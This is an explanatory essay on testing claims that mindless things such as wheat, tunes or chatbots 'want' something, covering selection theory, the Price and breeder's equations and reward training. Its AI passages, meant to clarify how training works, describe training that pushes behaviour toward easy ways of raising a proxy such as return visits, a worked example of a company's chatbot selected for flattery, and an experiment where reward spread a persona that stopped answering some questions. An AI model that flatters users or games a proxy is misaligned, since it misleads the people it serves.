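# Optimisation pressure without intent: how to judge claims that crops, memes, technologies and AI products have incentives

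## What it means for something without a mind to have an incentive

People often talk about crops, songs and software as though they had aims, saying that "wheat wanted to be planted", "the tune wants to be hummed" or "the chatbot wants you to come back". Taken literally, the first two claims are false, because wheat and tunes have no minds. Nobody has settled whether a chatbot can want anything.

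People who say that something without a mind has an incentive have often noticed a real process. Farmers resow grain from the plants they managed to harvest, singers repeat the tunes they remember, and companies keep the product versions that hold their customers. These are all cases of optimisation pressure, which is any process that repeatedly keeps or strengthens what scores higher on some criterion. After enough rounds, the results can look designed, whether or not anyone intended them.

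### Four meanings of the word

In the everyday sense, an incentive works by giving someone a motive. A salesman makes more calls because he expects a commission and wants it. This requires a mind that can represent an outcome and prefer it to others.

Economists more often use "incentive" to mean the payoffs that people face. A company that charges by the month earns more when subscribers stay, and this would be true even if its chatbot had no inner life. Many complaints about what a chatbot "wants" are actually about how its owner makes money.

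For wheat, "incentive" has yet another meaning. A field holds many different versions of the plant, called variants, and the farmer's way of harvesting acts as the selector by determining which variants supply next year's seed. If harvest after harvest moves the crop in one direction, people may describe that direction as something the wheat wanted. This is an as-if incentive. It belongs to the field and the harvest together rather than to any single plant, because each plant keeps the same genes all its life while the mix of plants changes.

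When engineers talk about the incentives they give a model in training, they mean a signal that scores the model's outputs and so determines which behaviour becomes more likely.

| "Incentive" as | What has it | "The chatbot wants you to come back", spelled out |
|---|---|---|
| a motive | a mind | The model represents your return as an outcome and prefers it |
| a payoff | the people behind the product | The company earns more when you return |
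| a direction of selection | a set of variants | Versions that bring users back stay in use, and others drop out |
| a training signal | a model in training | Training strengthened outputs that scored well, and those outputs bring users back |

Evidence for one kind of incentive is poor evidence for another. A company's accounts can show that returning users bring in money while its engineers train the model on ratings of accuracy. Even if training did reward return visits, that would not show that the finished model prefers anything. Wheat and tunes have no motives, and nobody trained them with a reward, so a claim that either has an incentive, if it is true at all, describes the direction of selection. Otherwise, it mistakenly attributes the incentives of farmers or singers to the wheat or the tune.

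### Variation, heredity and differential success

Selection is the kind of optimisation pressure that works by keeping and copying some variants more than others. In *The Units of Selection* (1970), the geneticist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's argument for it to three conditions: individuals in a population differ, they survive and reproduce at different rates as a result, and offspring take after their parents in those rates. While all three hold, the population will change.

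One of Lewontin's examples is a test-tube experiment. Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues mixed the building blocks of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, with an enzyme that copies it, and added a single RNA molecule as a template. The enzyme occasionally made copying mistakes, and one of the resulting mutants resisted a chemical that slows the copying. With that chemical present, the ordinary RNA took 4.1 minutes to double and the mutant took 2.0; without it, both took 1.0. Suppose a tube with the chemical starts with equal amounts of each. After 41 minutes the ordinary type has doubled ten times and the mutant just over twenty, so as long as the ingredients last, the mutant outnumbers it by more than 1,400 to one. In a tube without the chemical, the amounts stay equal. Someone who said that the RNA in the first tube "wanted" to resist the chemical would be describing an as-if incentive that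 exists only in that tube, although both tubes started with the same molecules.

Lewontin stressed how little the conditions require. They leave the mechanism of inheritance open, so cultural inheritance will do as well as genes. They don't require scarcity either, since two strains of bacteria that divide at different rates undergo selection even in a flask with more broth than either can use. This breadth allows anyone to apply the idea to tunes or software. Lewontin also thought that biologists had relied on it too much. He found almost no direct evidence for selection on units other than the individual organism, and he remarked on how widely his colleagues accepted the idea anyway. Researchers still have to look for evidence that the conditions are met in each case.

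Lewontin's wording requires fitness itself to pass from parent to offspring, a flaw that the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2007) explains in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*. The trait has to be heritable instead, as in Lewontin's own later version. Fitness, in the textbook definition that Godfrey-Smith quotes, is the average number of offspring an individual leaves, relative to the average for the population. Suppose tall people in one generation have more children than short people, and height runs in families. The next generation will be taller, even if height makes no difference to anyone's number of children from then on.

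Counting offspring can mislead too. Godfrey-Smith imagines two types of organism that reproduce by splitting in two, one every day and the other every second day. Every individual leaves two offspring, yet after ten days a founder of the fast type has 1,024 descendants and a founder of the slow type has 32. The fitness of a tune or a product version is therefore better understood as how fast its copies multiply compared with those of its rivals.

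According to Godfrey-Smith, variation need not be random, and biology draws no deep line between natural and artificial selection. A songwriter who sets out to write a catchy chorus still supplies a variant that listeners may or may not pass on. But the more the songwriter's skill accounts for the result, the less is left for selection to explain. If a disease kills one type faster than another and neither reproduces, the mix changes through culling alone, which Godfrey-Smith counts as only part of evolution by natural selection. A company that tries four versions of a product and drops three has culled. If its engineers then build the next four versions from the survivor, they have added heredity and fresh variation, and changes can accumulate.

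Researchers now use the same conditions as a checklist for software. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) describes small language models that copy themselves with heritable variation, which meets two of the conditions. The simplest of these models copied itself too well for the experimenters to see whether selection could improve it, so they deliberately built a poor copier and let it evolve in a population.

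### Replicators, vehicles and "selfish" genes

When selection does act, people can easily mistake what benefits from it. The evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins introduced the word "replicator" for anything that gets copied, such as a gene. A vehicle is the body that carries replicators. Dawkins writes in *This Is My Vision Of "Life"* that the vehicle works to copy the replicators inside it and is not itself copied. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection*, deer are the vehicles and genes for swiftness are the replicators. The philosopher David Hull preferred to call the deer an "interactor". The deer dies, but copies of its genes may go on for thousands of generations. For the tune, the counterpart to the deer is the human brain, which a colleague quoted in Dawkins's *Memes* describes as a vehicle for the ideas it passes on.

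Dawkins held that selection cannot happen without replicators. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* notes that other accounts require only reproduction, and Godfrey-Smith agrees. On his view, offspring need only resemble their parents more than they resemble randomly chosen members of the parents' generation. This makes it easier to apply selection to songs, which few people repeat exactly.

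The philosopher Mary Midgley objected to the phrase "selfish gene" in *Gene-juggling*, writing that "genes cannot be selfish or unselfish, any more than atoms can be jealous." Dawkins (1981), in *In Defence of Selfish Genes*, answered that biologists define the word by effects, not motives. An entity behaves altruistically if its behaviour raises another's chances of survival and lowers its own, and selfishly if the effect is the reverse. By this definition, an oak could be altruistic if it grew fewer leaves than would suit it best and so cast less shade on the saplings around it. Selection might even favour such an oak if the saplings were its close relatives.

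The same definition explains how selfish genes can build unselfish animals. Genes that make a mother care for her young tend to survive in the infants she cares for, while genes that make her neglect them tend to die with the infants, so genes for care spread through the population. The mother gives up food, spends effort and takes risks, but the beneficiary, the entity whose copying the trait promotes, is the gene, which has copies in her offspring. "Selfish" describes the gene and "unselfish" describes the mother, so the two words do not conflict.

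Having an incentive doesn't require calculation. Dawkins's example is the small cleaner fish that picks parasites off larger fish, sometimes from inside their mouths. The large fish could eat the cleaner afterwards but usually lets it go. Because both kinds of fish keep returning to the same spot, sparing a good cleaner benefits the large fish more than a single meal would. The large fish doesn't need to work out this benefit, as a biologist would, because a habit of letting cleaners go is enough.

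Dawkins's reply answers the charge that "selfish gene" is nonsense, since a writer may give a word a technical meaning as long as he sticks to it. Midgley's complaint still has some force as a warning that readers bring the ordinary meaning with them. Dawkins conceded that if he wrote of a selfish elephant, he would have to say over and over which sense he meant, because an elephant may well have feelings like ours. Philosophers still disagree about when such agent language is justified, but on this point a chatbot is closer to the elephant than to the gene, because it converses and a listener can easily take "wants" as a report of a motive. Language about purpose is also hard to give up. Dawkins observes in *Replicators and Vehicles* that wings are plainly for flying, yet in his view DNA is not "for" anything.

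### Training by reward

Many AI models go through a stage of training that looks much like selection. The model produces answers to a prompt, and a rule called the reward function scores each one. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable, and the cycle repeats. As in breeding, there is variation, a criterion for selecting among the variants, and a gradual shift towards what scores well.

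A breeder starts with many plants and discards most of them, whereas this kind of training adjusts a single model throughout, and nothing reproduces. If "selection" is the right word, it applies to patterns inside the model. Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, use the word this way, saying that training selects a pattern when the pattern gains influence over what the model does.

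*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) shows this in an experiment with a small language model. The researchers first taught the model two ways of responding to multiple-choice questions. As "Alice" it answered correctly when the question was labelled A and refused when it was labelled B. As "Bob" it did the opposite. The questions were identical under both labels, and the model opened each response with one name or the other, about half the time each. The researchers then trained it on A-labelled questions only, rewarding correct answers and nothing else. The model came to respond only as Alice. Its accuracy rose from 40 to 63 per cent on A-labelled questions and fell from 40 per cent to zero on B-labelled ones, which it had previously been able to answer as Bob. Saying "Alice" earned no reward, but the name spread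 because it came together with correct answers. Biologists call this a correlated trait. The researchers acknowledge that the set-up is artificial, though they saw the same pattern in three other models.

The mathematics shows how close the resemblance is. Let *w* be the share of one behaviour in the model's output, *r* the average reward it earns, and *R* the average reward over all behaviours. In evolutionary game theory the replicator equation describes how shares change under selection:

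rate of change of *w* = *w* × (*r* − *R*)

A behaviour's share changes at the rate *w* × (*r* − *R*), where *w* is its current share, *r* is what it earns and *R* is the average, so behaviours that earn more than the average grow and those that earn less shrink. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) presents this equation as what certain standard learning rules approach as their steps become very small, a result it credits to Börgers and Sarin in 1997. In the simplified model of ordinary gradient training that Barzdukas and colleagues analyse, the same quantity instead gives the rate of change of a behaviour's logit, the raw number that the model converts into a probability.

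That small difference favours whatever is already common. Suppose one behaviour always earns a reward of 1 and another always earns 0. Under the replicator equation, the odds on the better one grow at the same proportional rate whether it starts at 1 per cent of outputs or at 50. Under the gradient rule, they grow about 25 times more slowly from 1 per cent than from 50. If two behaviours tie for the highest reward, the replicator equation keeps the ratio between them constant, but Barzdukas and colleagues prove that under the gradient rule the one that starts out more common increases its lead. Rarity therefore holds back a good variant in this kind of training more than it holds back a good mutant in a flask of broth. Both calculations are simplifications. *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* (2026) says it uses the replicator equation for its own analysis because the equation is easy to solve, and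 warns that standard training does not literally follow it.

*Reward is not the optimization target* argues that a model trained by reward need not want reward. Reward for picking up litter strengthens whatever circuits recognise litter and go after it, and a model with those circuits need not care about the score or know that it exists. Dawkins argues similarly that selection for gene copies produced mothers that look after their infants without knowing anything about genes.

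The reward function is also rarely what its designers care about. They care whether an answer helps somebody, but that is hard to measure, so they score a measurable proxy such as clicks or ratings. They choose a proxy that tracked their purpose in the cases they have seen. Hard optimisation then pushes behaviour towards the easiest ways of raising the proxy, including ways that were rare in those cases and do nothing for the purpose. Economists call this Goodhart's law: the harder people push on a measure, the worse it tracks what it stood for.

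Return visits are a proxy of this kind. A person may come back to a chatbot because its last answer solved the problem, or because it did not, and the count goes up by one either way.

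## Turning "it wants" into a claim that can be tested

A rising count of return visits leaves open why people came back, and the spread of a crop or a tune leaves open why it spread. To say that the thing "wanted" to spread fills the gap with a metaphor. The philosopher Jerry Fodor had no objection to metaphors in science, but in a 2007 article, which the writer Steven Poole quotes, he asked that they be the sort that "can, in a pinch, be cashed". For claims about what a mindless thing wants, five questions do the cashing:

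1. What varies?
2. What leaves copies, or stays in use?
3. What decides which variants those are?
4. Who or what does the choosing, and with how much foresight?
5. What would we see if the claim were false?

The list starts with Lewontin's conditions because nothing can undergo selection unless it varies and passes on its differences. It then separates the criterion from the chooser. Harvesting with a sickle may select the same ears of wheat as a seed merchant would, but only the merchant can decide to select for something else. The last question is needed because a claim that fits every outcome can't explain why one happened rather than another.

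We can practise on the claim that the genes of cocker spaniels cleverly manipulate people into breeding the dogs by making them too cute to resist. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich present this claim in *The Selfish Machine?* only to criticise it, but people make many claims of the same form in earnest.

Spaniels vary in their ears, coats and tempers, partly because their genes differ. Puppies inherit copies of the gene variants, so the claim has to be about the variants. A variant leaves more copies if the dogs carrying it are bred more often, and breeders choose dogs for the looks and behaviour that people like. Breeders plan ahead, pairing two dogs to produce a particular kind of puppy.

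Those answers amount to the plainer claim that variants producing floppy ears became more common because breeders preferred to breed from floppy-eared dogs. This would be false if floppy-eared dogs left no more puppies than their littermates, which kennel records might show. It would also be false if they left more for some other reason, such as better health, in which case breeders would pick the same dogs even if they could not see the ears.

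The testable version of the claim no longer includes the word "manipulate". A breeder who wanted a floppy-eared dog and got one was not tricked, so using the word would require separate evidence that breeders acted on a false belief or against their own interests.

Foresight also differs from trait to trait. As Boudry and Friederich recount, Darwin began with methodical selection, in which breeders work towards a result they have in mind, and moved on to unconscious selection, in which people change a breed or crop without aiming to. A breeder can do both at once. When she picks a dog for its ears, she also selects its teeth, hips and hearing, whether or not she has thought about them.

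### Selection of a trait and selection for it

In *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, the philosopher Elliott Sober (2008) distinguishes selection *for* a trait from selection *of* a trait. There is selection for a trait when having it causes organisms to survive and reproduce better, and selection of a trait when the organisms that have it do better on average, for whatever reason.

He took his illustration from his young son's toy, in a 1984 passage that the blog post *Is Hodges' model a selection machine?* (2017) reproduces. The toy is a closed cylinder containing balls and a stack of discs with holes, which are largest in the top disc and smallest in the bottom one. Shaking it well sends the smallest balls to the bottom and leaves bigger ones on the levels above. Balls of the same size also happen to be the same colour, and the smallest are black. The shaking therefore selects both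 small balls and black balls, but it selects *for* small size only, because a large ball painted black would still stop at an upper disc.

Living things have many traits that spread only because they accompany a useful one. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but only the pumping keeps the animal alive. *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws* (Sober, 2010) describes two ways in which biologists explain such pairings. A single gene may have two effects, one useful and the other useless or even harmful, and selection for the useful effect spreads both. Or two genes may lie close together on a chromosome, so that selection for one also spreads the other, which is known as hitchhiking. The name "Alice" in the language-model experiment also spread by hitchhiking.

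Many claims about what a thing "wants" mistake a trait that spread for the trait that caused the spreading. Breeders may have chosen certain spaniels for their ears, or they may have chosen them for a gentle temper that happened to come with those ears.

### Fodor's objection

Fodor argued in *Against Darwinism* that when two traits always occur together, natural selection cannot settle which one it selected for. Suppose that in a certain pond every small dark speck in the air is a fly. Selection may have favoured frogs that snap at flies or frogs that snap at specks, but the same frogs survive on either account. The accounts differ only about what would happen elsewhere, such as in a pond where most of the specks were pellets.

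Fodor thought that only two things could make one account true and the other false. One is a chooser with a purpose. If Granny breeds zinnias to sell at market, she selects for market value because that is her purpose, even if the flowers that fetch the best prices all have elaborate roots. Nature has no purpose, so this cannot apply to natural selection. The other is a general law about which traits win. Fodor doubted that any exist, since what helps an animal depends so heavily on its circumstances. Being green is useful against a green background, for example, unless it also hides the animal from its mates. He concluded that the theory of natural selection cannot explain why populations have the traits they do.

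A third candidate is the structure of the mechanism itself. Fodor came close to granting this when he accepted, in a note on the sorting toy, that the toy's structure settles what it sorts for. Sober asks why the same should not be true of mechanisms in nature. A frog gets food from a fly and would get none from a pellet, whether or not anyone has a purpose.

People can also test the traits separately. If whisky with ice makes a man tipsy, he can find out which ingredient did it by trying whisky without ice and then iced water without whisky. Fodor and his later co-author Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini accepted this, and also that there is a fact about which of two correlated traits causes reproductive success. But they denied that natural selection could distinguish the two. Sober replies that "selection for" is just a name for that causal fact, so they had already conceded that there is selection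 for one trait rather than the other. I think Sober has the better argument, and the fact they conceded is all that anyone needs for testing claims. Biologists routinely run this kind of experiment by disabling one gene, then the other, then both, and comparing how the organisms do.

An exchange of letters about polar bears shows the limits of the experiments. Fodor had asked whether selection favoured the bears for being white or for matching their surroundings. In a 2007 letter to the London Review of Books, the philosopher Tim Lewens suggested dyeing the bears green. If they do as well as before, selection favoured some other trait that accompanied whiteness, such as warm fur. If they do worse, the test still cannot separate whiteness from camouflage, because a green bear on snow has lost both. Blackburn (2007), in *Why Pigs Don't Have Wings*, a letter on the same page, used evidence from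 other animals instead. Ptarmigan and mountain hares change colour with the seasons, which suggests that matching the background helps everywhere and that whiteness helps only where the background is white. An answer to the fifth question should therefore name the rival explanation that the evidence would rule out.

Fodor's point about circumstances is still useful as a rule that claims have to include the environment. Sober gives the example of R. A. Fisher's 1930 model of the sex ratio, in which a population mates at random and sons and daughters take equal resources to rear. If 60 males and 40 females produce 120 young, the average male has two and the average female three, because every youngster has one father and one mother. Parents who produce daughters will then have more grandchildren. This advantage shrinks as females become more common and disappears when the numbers are equal.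 The claim "daughters are better" is therefore false as a general law, but exact when it includes these conditions.

Breeders can be wrong about which trait they select for, so Granny's purpose does not settle what she selects for in her zinnias, contrary to Fodor. A breeder who means to pick calm dogs may in fact be selecting for drooping ears, because they make a dog look calm to her. Asking her would only reveal her purpose, so to find out, someone would have to compare her choices with the dogs' behaviour.

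### When agent language is justified

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought the word "wants" was useful for predicting behaviour, even though restating a claim in causal terms can make the word seem unnecessary. In what he called the intentional stance, we treat a thing as an agent with beliefs and goals, and predict its behaviour from what would serve those goals. A chess player who assumes that a program is trying to win can anticipate many of its moves without reading its code.

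Dennett also held that there can be reasons nobody has ever thought of, which he called "free-floating rationales". The online digest *Book Summaries* explains the term in its notes on his account of evolution. One example is the benefit a large fish gets from sparing its cleaner. A biologist who looks for that benefit learns something about why the large fish has this habit.

Okasha (2022) argues in *Goal Attributions in Biology* that a single trait can have a function, but only a whole organism can have a goal, and only if its traits work towards the same end. He calls this condition unity of purpose. Organisms usually meet it, but there are exceptions. In one species of fruit fly, some males carry a variant of the X chromosome that disrupts sperm carrying a Y. These males produce far fewer working sperm, which harms the fly but benefits the variant. Similarly, an ant infected with a liver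 fluke climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep may eat it. The climb serves no goal of the ant's, but it helps the fluke get into a sheep, which it must do to complete its life cycle.

By this standard, "spaniel genes" is a poor subject for the verb "want". Breeders who prefer gentle dogs spread some of the breed's gene variants at the expense of others, so spaniel genes don't benefit as a group. The claim has to name particular variants.

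Even where the language of wanting fits, it can mislead people about mechanism. Portia spiders take detours around obstacles to reach their prey, even when they lose sight of it on the way, and they appear to survey the ground before setting off. Okasha reports that experiments found no planning. The spider follows a simple rule about horizontal lines in its field of view. We can therefore say that the detour serves to catch prey, but not that the spider has a plan.

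Godfrey-Smith distrusts agent language more deeply. In a passage from his 2009 book, quoted in Veit's *Agential thinking* (2021), he calls it a trap because people who start to think about little agents with agendas find it hard to stop. Another passage, reproduced in the blog post *Reply to Peter Godfrey-Smith on selfish memes* (2013), describes two kinds of story that people find especially compelling. In one, a large, benevolent agent arranges everything for the best. In the other, small hidden agents work against us; his examples are demons, Freud's id, and selfish genes and memes. The scheming spaniel gene fits the second kind, which is a reason to check the claim more carefully, though it could still be true.

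Dennett objected that Godfrey-Smith's book contained no examples of biologists whom agent language had led astray. The exchange appears in Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues (2011), *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, a set of reviews of the book with the author's replies. Godfrey-Smith admitted that he had not tallied the method's successes and failures, and instead offered a model by Jeff Fletcher and Michael Doebeli. In the model, some organisms carry gene A and others carry gene B. Either gene makes its carrier release a chemical that helps its neighbours, but an organism with both genes dies. Suppose that releasing the chemical lowers an organism's fitness by 1 and receiving it raises fitness by 3. If A-carriers always meet B-carriers, each gains 2, while organisms with neither gene meet only one another and gain nothing. Both genes spread, even though A-carriers never help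 other A-carriers.

A biologist who assumed that altruism lasts only when a gene helps its own copies would expect these helpers to die out. Defenders of agent language can answer that A and B are trading favours. Godfrey-Smith responds that this adds nothing to the fact that helpers meet helpers and both do well. The model shows that asking "who benefits?" can lead someone to look for the wrong thing, but its population is invented, and Dennett had asked for real mistakes.

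### Does a breeder's foresight make the gene's viewpoint false?

Boudry and Friederich grant that the story about spaniel genes is not strictly wrong, but they call it misleading because the breeders' taste already explains the ears. They think the idea of selfish replicators explains most when no intentional agent does the selecting. It works well for superstitions and catchy tunes, which people pass on without much reflection, and explains less as people begin to shape their traditions deliberately.

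In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry proposes that a thing has interests only if its effects influence how often it is copied relative to alternatives. Neither a moth with deceptive wing markings nor its genes are aware of the deception, but Boudry says the genes have an interest in it because how common they become in later generations depends on whether it works. Without such a feedback loop, he sees only the appearance of an interest. He uses this test to deny that a deployed chatbot has interests, as part of a wider argument that people have domesticated AI.

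The spaniel gene passes the test because a variant for floppy ears becomes more or less common depending on whether breeders like the ears. A breeder's choice of dogs provides this feedback just as well as a hungry bird's choice of prey. The breeder's foresight therefore doesn't make the gene's-eye view false, though it may make that view redundant, depending on what the breeder foresees.

The breeder chose the ears on purpose, so her reasons are a better guide to how they will change than the past success of the floppy-ear variants. Suppose that dog-show judges begin to favour short ears. Anyone who had talked to the judges could predict that floppy ears would become rarer, whereas the variants' long success would suggest the opposite.

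But suppose a variant like the fruit fly's turned up in her kennel and destroyed the sperm that would have produced sons. Litter after litter would be female, and the variant would spread through the daughters. Neither the breeder's wishes nor the good of the dogs would explain this, and she would find the cause fastest by asking what was being copied. Once she had identified the variant, she could stop breeding from the dogs that carried it, and her decisions would again explain which variants spread.

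## Measuring whether selection is at work and how strong it is

Suppose a spaniel breeder's records show that floppy ears have become more common over ten years. Buyers may have preferred them. But a few floppy-eared dogs may have had large litters by luck, or a change of diet may have made every puppy's ears droop more than its parents' did. Biologists have equations for telling these possibilities apart, and they also work on software because they only require counting the copies and measuring the trait.

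### The Price equation

George Price, a chemist who turned to evolutionary theory, wanted a general definition of selection that left out preferences and decisions. In *The Nature of Selection* (Price 1995), written around 1971 and published after his death, he imagined a row of flasks holding solutions of different strengths, with someone pouring a little from each into its own beaker. If more comes out of the stronger flasks, the beakers' combined contents are stronger than the flasks' were. For Price, selection has occurred whenever the amounts taken are non-randomly related to a property, whatever the cause. "Random selection" is therefore not selection. He thought any shopper who had paid for selected eggs would agree on learning that the seller had picked them at random.

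Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, gives the equation in this form:

Δz̄ = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w*Δ*z*)

Here *z* is a parent's value for some trait, and *w* is its relative fitness, meaning the number of copies it leaves divided by the average number. Δ*z* is the difference in the trait between the copies and the parent. The change in the average trait equals the covariance of fitness with the trait, plus the average product of fitness and the change in copying. The covariance is positive when parents with more of the trait leave more copies. Gardner calls the covariance term selection and the other term transmission.

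Suppose a company's chatbot uses three styles of reply equally often. The styles score 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 on a flattery scale from 0 to 1. After one round of testing, the company copies them in proportion to 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2.

| Flattery | Copied in proportion to | Relative fitness | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.909 | 33.3% | 30.3% |
| 0.4 | 1.1 | 1.000 | 33.3% | 33.3% |
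| 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.091 | 33.3% | 36.4% |

Average flattery rises from 0.40 to about 0.412. The copies are exact, so the transmission term is zero and the covariance, 0.012, accounts for the whole change.

Now suppose an editor tones down the flattery in every copy by 0.02. The covariance is still 0.012, but the transmission term is −0.02, and average flattery falls to about 0.392. Someone who saw only the averages would conclude that the company was selecting against flattery, when it was selecting for flattery as strongly as before.

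Nettle (2020) simulated the same problem with songs in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*. In each of 20 generations, 1,000 singers learned from five singers in the generation before, and the songs became steadily simpler in every version. In one version, learners preferred teachers with simple songs, which is selection. In another, they chose teachers at random but forgot details and filled the gaps with something more predictable. In a third, they preferred teachers with elaborate songs but forgot so much that the songs became simpler anyway. The graphs of average song complexity look almost identical in all three versions. This confusion seldom arises with genes, because cells copy DNA without favouring one message over another, but people who copy a song or rewrite a prompt change it in consistent directions.

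The equation has a reputation for being empty. Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues compared it to a footballer saying that his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner replied that a child learning the game has to be told exactly that. Both have a point. The equation follows from the definitions of its terms, so it can't be wrong, and it can't forecast the next round, when the covariance may be different. But investigators can use it to identify which two quantities to measure, and with Nettle's songs, measuring them is enough to separate three histories that otherwise look the same.

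The equation also extends to the training of a single model, where nothing leaves copies. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, derives from it a general formula for the change in any set of parameters:

change = **M** × **f** + **b** + noise

The force **f** is the slope of performance against each parameter. The metric **M** determines how far a given force moves each parameter, and the bias **b** covers changes from other sources, such as momentum from earlier steps. In a population, **M** is the variation available to selection. As the population narrows towards a single point, the slope becomes the gradient that engineers use in training, and the algorithm has to supply **M** in some other way. Frank calls this a mathematical structure, not an empirical hypothesis, so the fact that a training run fits the formula is no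 evidence that it rewarded flattery. Someone would have to measure whether more flattering outputs scored higher.

### From selection to response

Breeders want to know how much of their selecting will show up in the next generation. They use a simpler formula, the breeder's equation:

*R* = *h*² × *S*

*S*, the selection differential, is the difference between the chosen parents' average and the whole population's. *R*, the response, is how far the offspring's average moves from the population's. Heritability, *h*², is the share of the trait's variation that comes from genetic differences whose effects add up. If a breeder's dogs have ears 20 centimetres long on average, the ones she breeds from average 22, and heritability is 0.4, she can expect the puppies' ears to grow to an average of 20.8 centimetres.

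*S* is the covariance in the Price equation. In the chatbot example it is 0.012, and exact copying makes heritability 1. If rewriting preserved only half of each style's difference from the average, flattery would rise by 0.006. If it preserved none, flattery would not rise, however long the company selected for it. *An Alternative to the Breeder's and Lande's Equations* (Houchmandzadeh, 2013) points out that the formula relies heavily on the parents' genetic values following a bell curve, which nobody can observe directly.

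To compare selection on different traits, such as ears and beaks, biologists estimate how much relative fitness changes when a trait increases by one standard deviation, a measure of its spread. Svensson (2023) reports in *Phenotypic selection in natural populations* that the first large survey of published estimates found an average of 0.16, or a 16 per cent change in fitness. A later analysis of studies with repeated measurements suggested that the true figure could be as low as 0.05, because small samples exaggerate the strength of selection. Svensson still considers 0.05 strong selection.

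### How long a favoured variant takes to spread

If one variant leaves 1 + *s* copies for every copy that its rival leaves, the ratio between them is multiplied by 1 + *s* in each generation. This ratio is the variant's odds: at 1 per cent of the population the odds are 1 to 99, and at 99 per cent they are 99 to 1. The number of generations it takes to get from one share to another is therefore

*t* = ln(final odds ÷ starting odds) ÷ ln(1 + *s*)

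When a variant's share rises from 1 to 99 per cent, its odds multiply by 9,801. With an advantage of 1 per cent per generation, this takes about 920 generations (ln 9,801 ÷ ln 1.01, or 9.19 ÷ 0.00995). With an advantage of 10 per cent, it takes about 96.

How long this is in years depends on the length of the cycle.

| Length of one cycle | Time from 1% to 99% if *s* = 1% | If *s* = 10% |
|---|---|---|
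| A year, as for an annual crop | about 920 years | 96 years |
| 60 days, as for malaria parasites | 150 years | 16 years |
| A week | 18 years | 22 months |
| A day | 2.5 years | 3 months |

A faster copying cycle doesn't speed up selection if the advantage per cycle shrinks in proportion. A variant that gains 1 per cent a day gains about 7 per cent a week, so a company that replaces one weekly round of copying with seven daily rounds, each a seventh as selective, gets about the same amount of selection per week.

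A variant spends most of its rise too rare to notice. With a 1 per cent advantage, it needs about 695 generations to go from one copy in 100,000 to one in 100, and then about 460 more to reach half the population. An observer who starts watching when it reaches one copy in 100 sees a variant that seems to come from nowhere, although its advantage has been constant.

For this reason, biologists plot the logarithm of the odds. A constant advantage then gives a straight line whose slope measures the strength of selection, as Barton (2016) shows in lecture slides. A bend in the line means the advantage has changed.

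The same formula can be used in reverse to estimate the strength of selection from the shares at two points in time. *Revisiting the Evolution of Lactase Persistence* applies this method to a gene variant that allows adults to digest the sugar in milk. Among the Toda, a people of southern India, the variant makes up 61 per cent of copies of the gene. Its starting share was 7.8 per cent, assuming that every copy arrived with herders from the Eurasian steppe 125 generations ago. The odds have grown about eighteenfold since then, or 2.4 per cent per generation. The calculation attributes all of that growth to selection, but two shares alone can't show whether luck contributed.

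### When chance outweighs selection

Those formulas assume an infinitely large population. Hastings, Hardy and colleagues (2020), in *Incorporating genetic selection into individual-based models of malaria and other infectious diseases*, explain how chance affects the outcome in a finite one. Ten drug-resistant infections with a 5 per cent advantage should lead to 10.5 on average in the next generation, but the actual number must be whole, so it varies around 10.5 and is occasionally zero. A new mutation starts as a single copy, and even with a 5 per cent advantage it dies out by chance between 90 and 99 per cent of the time.

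A common variant is unlikely to disappear quickly, but its share still changes at random, which biologists call drift. In a population of *N*, drift alone takes on the order of *N* generations to eliminate one of two variants, while selection takes on the order of 1/*s*, where *s* is the advantage of the favoured variant. Chance therefore tends to decide the outcome when *N* is well below 1/*s*, which for an advantage of 1 per cent means well below 100. If a variant with that advantage starts out as half the population, the standard approximation gives it only a 55 per cent chance of taking over a population of 20, but a chance above 99.9 per cent in a population of 1,000.

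The *N* in this comparison is usually smaller than the headcount, because some individuals leave far more descendants than others. Hastings and colleagues note that a few heavily bitten people may pass on much of the malaria infection.

The *s* in the formulas also measures a difference in how often versions are copied, not in how good they are. When a company tests two versions of a product and keeps only the winner, a version that scores 1 per cent better can take over in a single round, provided the test has enough users to tell which version is better. With too few users, random error in the measurements brings chance back into the selection, and the company will often keep the worse version.

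Luck also affects the Price equation, since a few fortunate litters can produce a covariance between dogs' ears and their number of puppies even if no buyer cares about ears. Gardner's solution is to replace the number of copies each parent left with the number it could be expected to leave. Researchers can't observe an expected number, so in practice they have to repeat the process and see whether it keeps going in the same direction.

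### Traits that move together

Even when a covariance is consistent, the trait may only be accompanying another one that matters, as colour accompanied size in Sober's sorting toy. Lande and Arnold (1983), in *The Measurement of Selection on Correlated Characters*, showed biologists how to measure such side effects. They distinguished the selection differential, the total shift in a trait, from the selection gradient, the trait's effect on fitness when the other measured traits are held constant. Multiple regression estimates the gradient for each trait.

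One of their datasets came from 94 bugs that Arnold collected on the shore of Lake Michigan after a storm, 39 of them alive and 55 dead. Holsinger (2017) reproduces the figures in *Selection on multiple characters*. The gradient for the size of the thorax, the middle section of the body, was strongly positive, at 0.58. This means that if two bugs were alike in the other measurements, the one with the larger thorax was more likely to survive. Measuring only the thorax would have missed this effect, because the survivors' average thorax size was 0.06 of a standard deviation below the average for all the bugs.

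Large thoraxes tended to come with large wings, which reduced survival. Wing size had a gradient of −0.74 and a correlation of 0.71 with thorax size, so it contributed −0.74 × 0.71, or −0.53, to the shift in thorax size. The head and a plate on the back together contributed another −0.12. Adding these contributions to the direct effect of 0.58 gives −0.07, which matches the observed shift apart from rounding.

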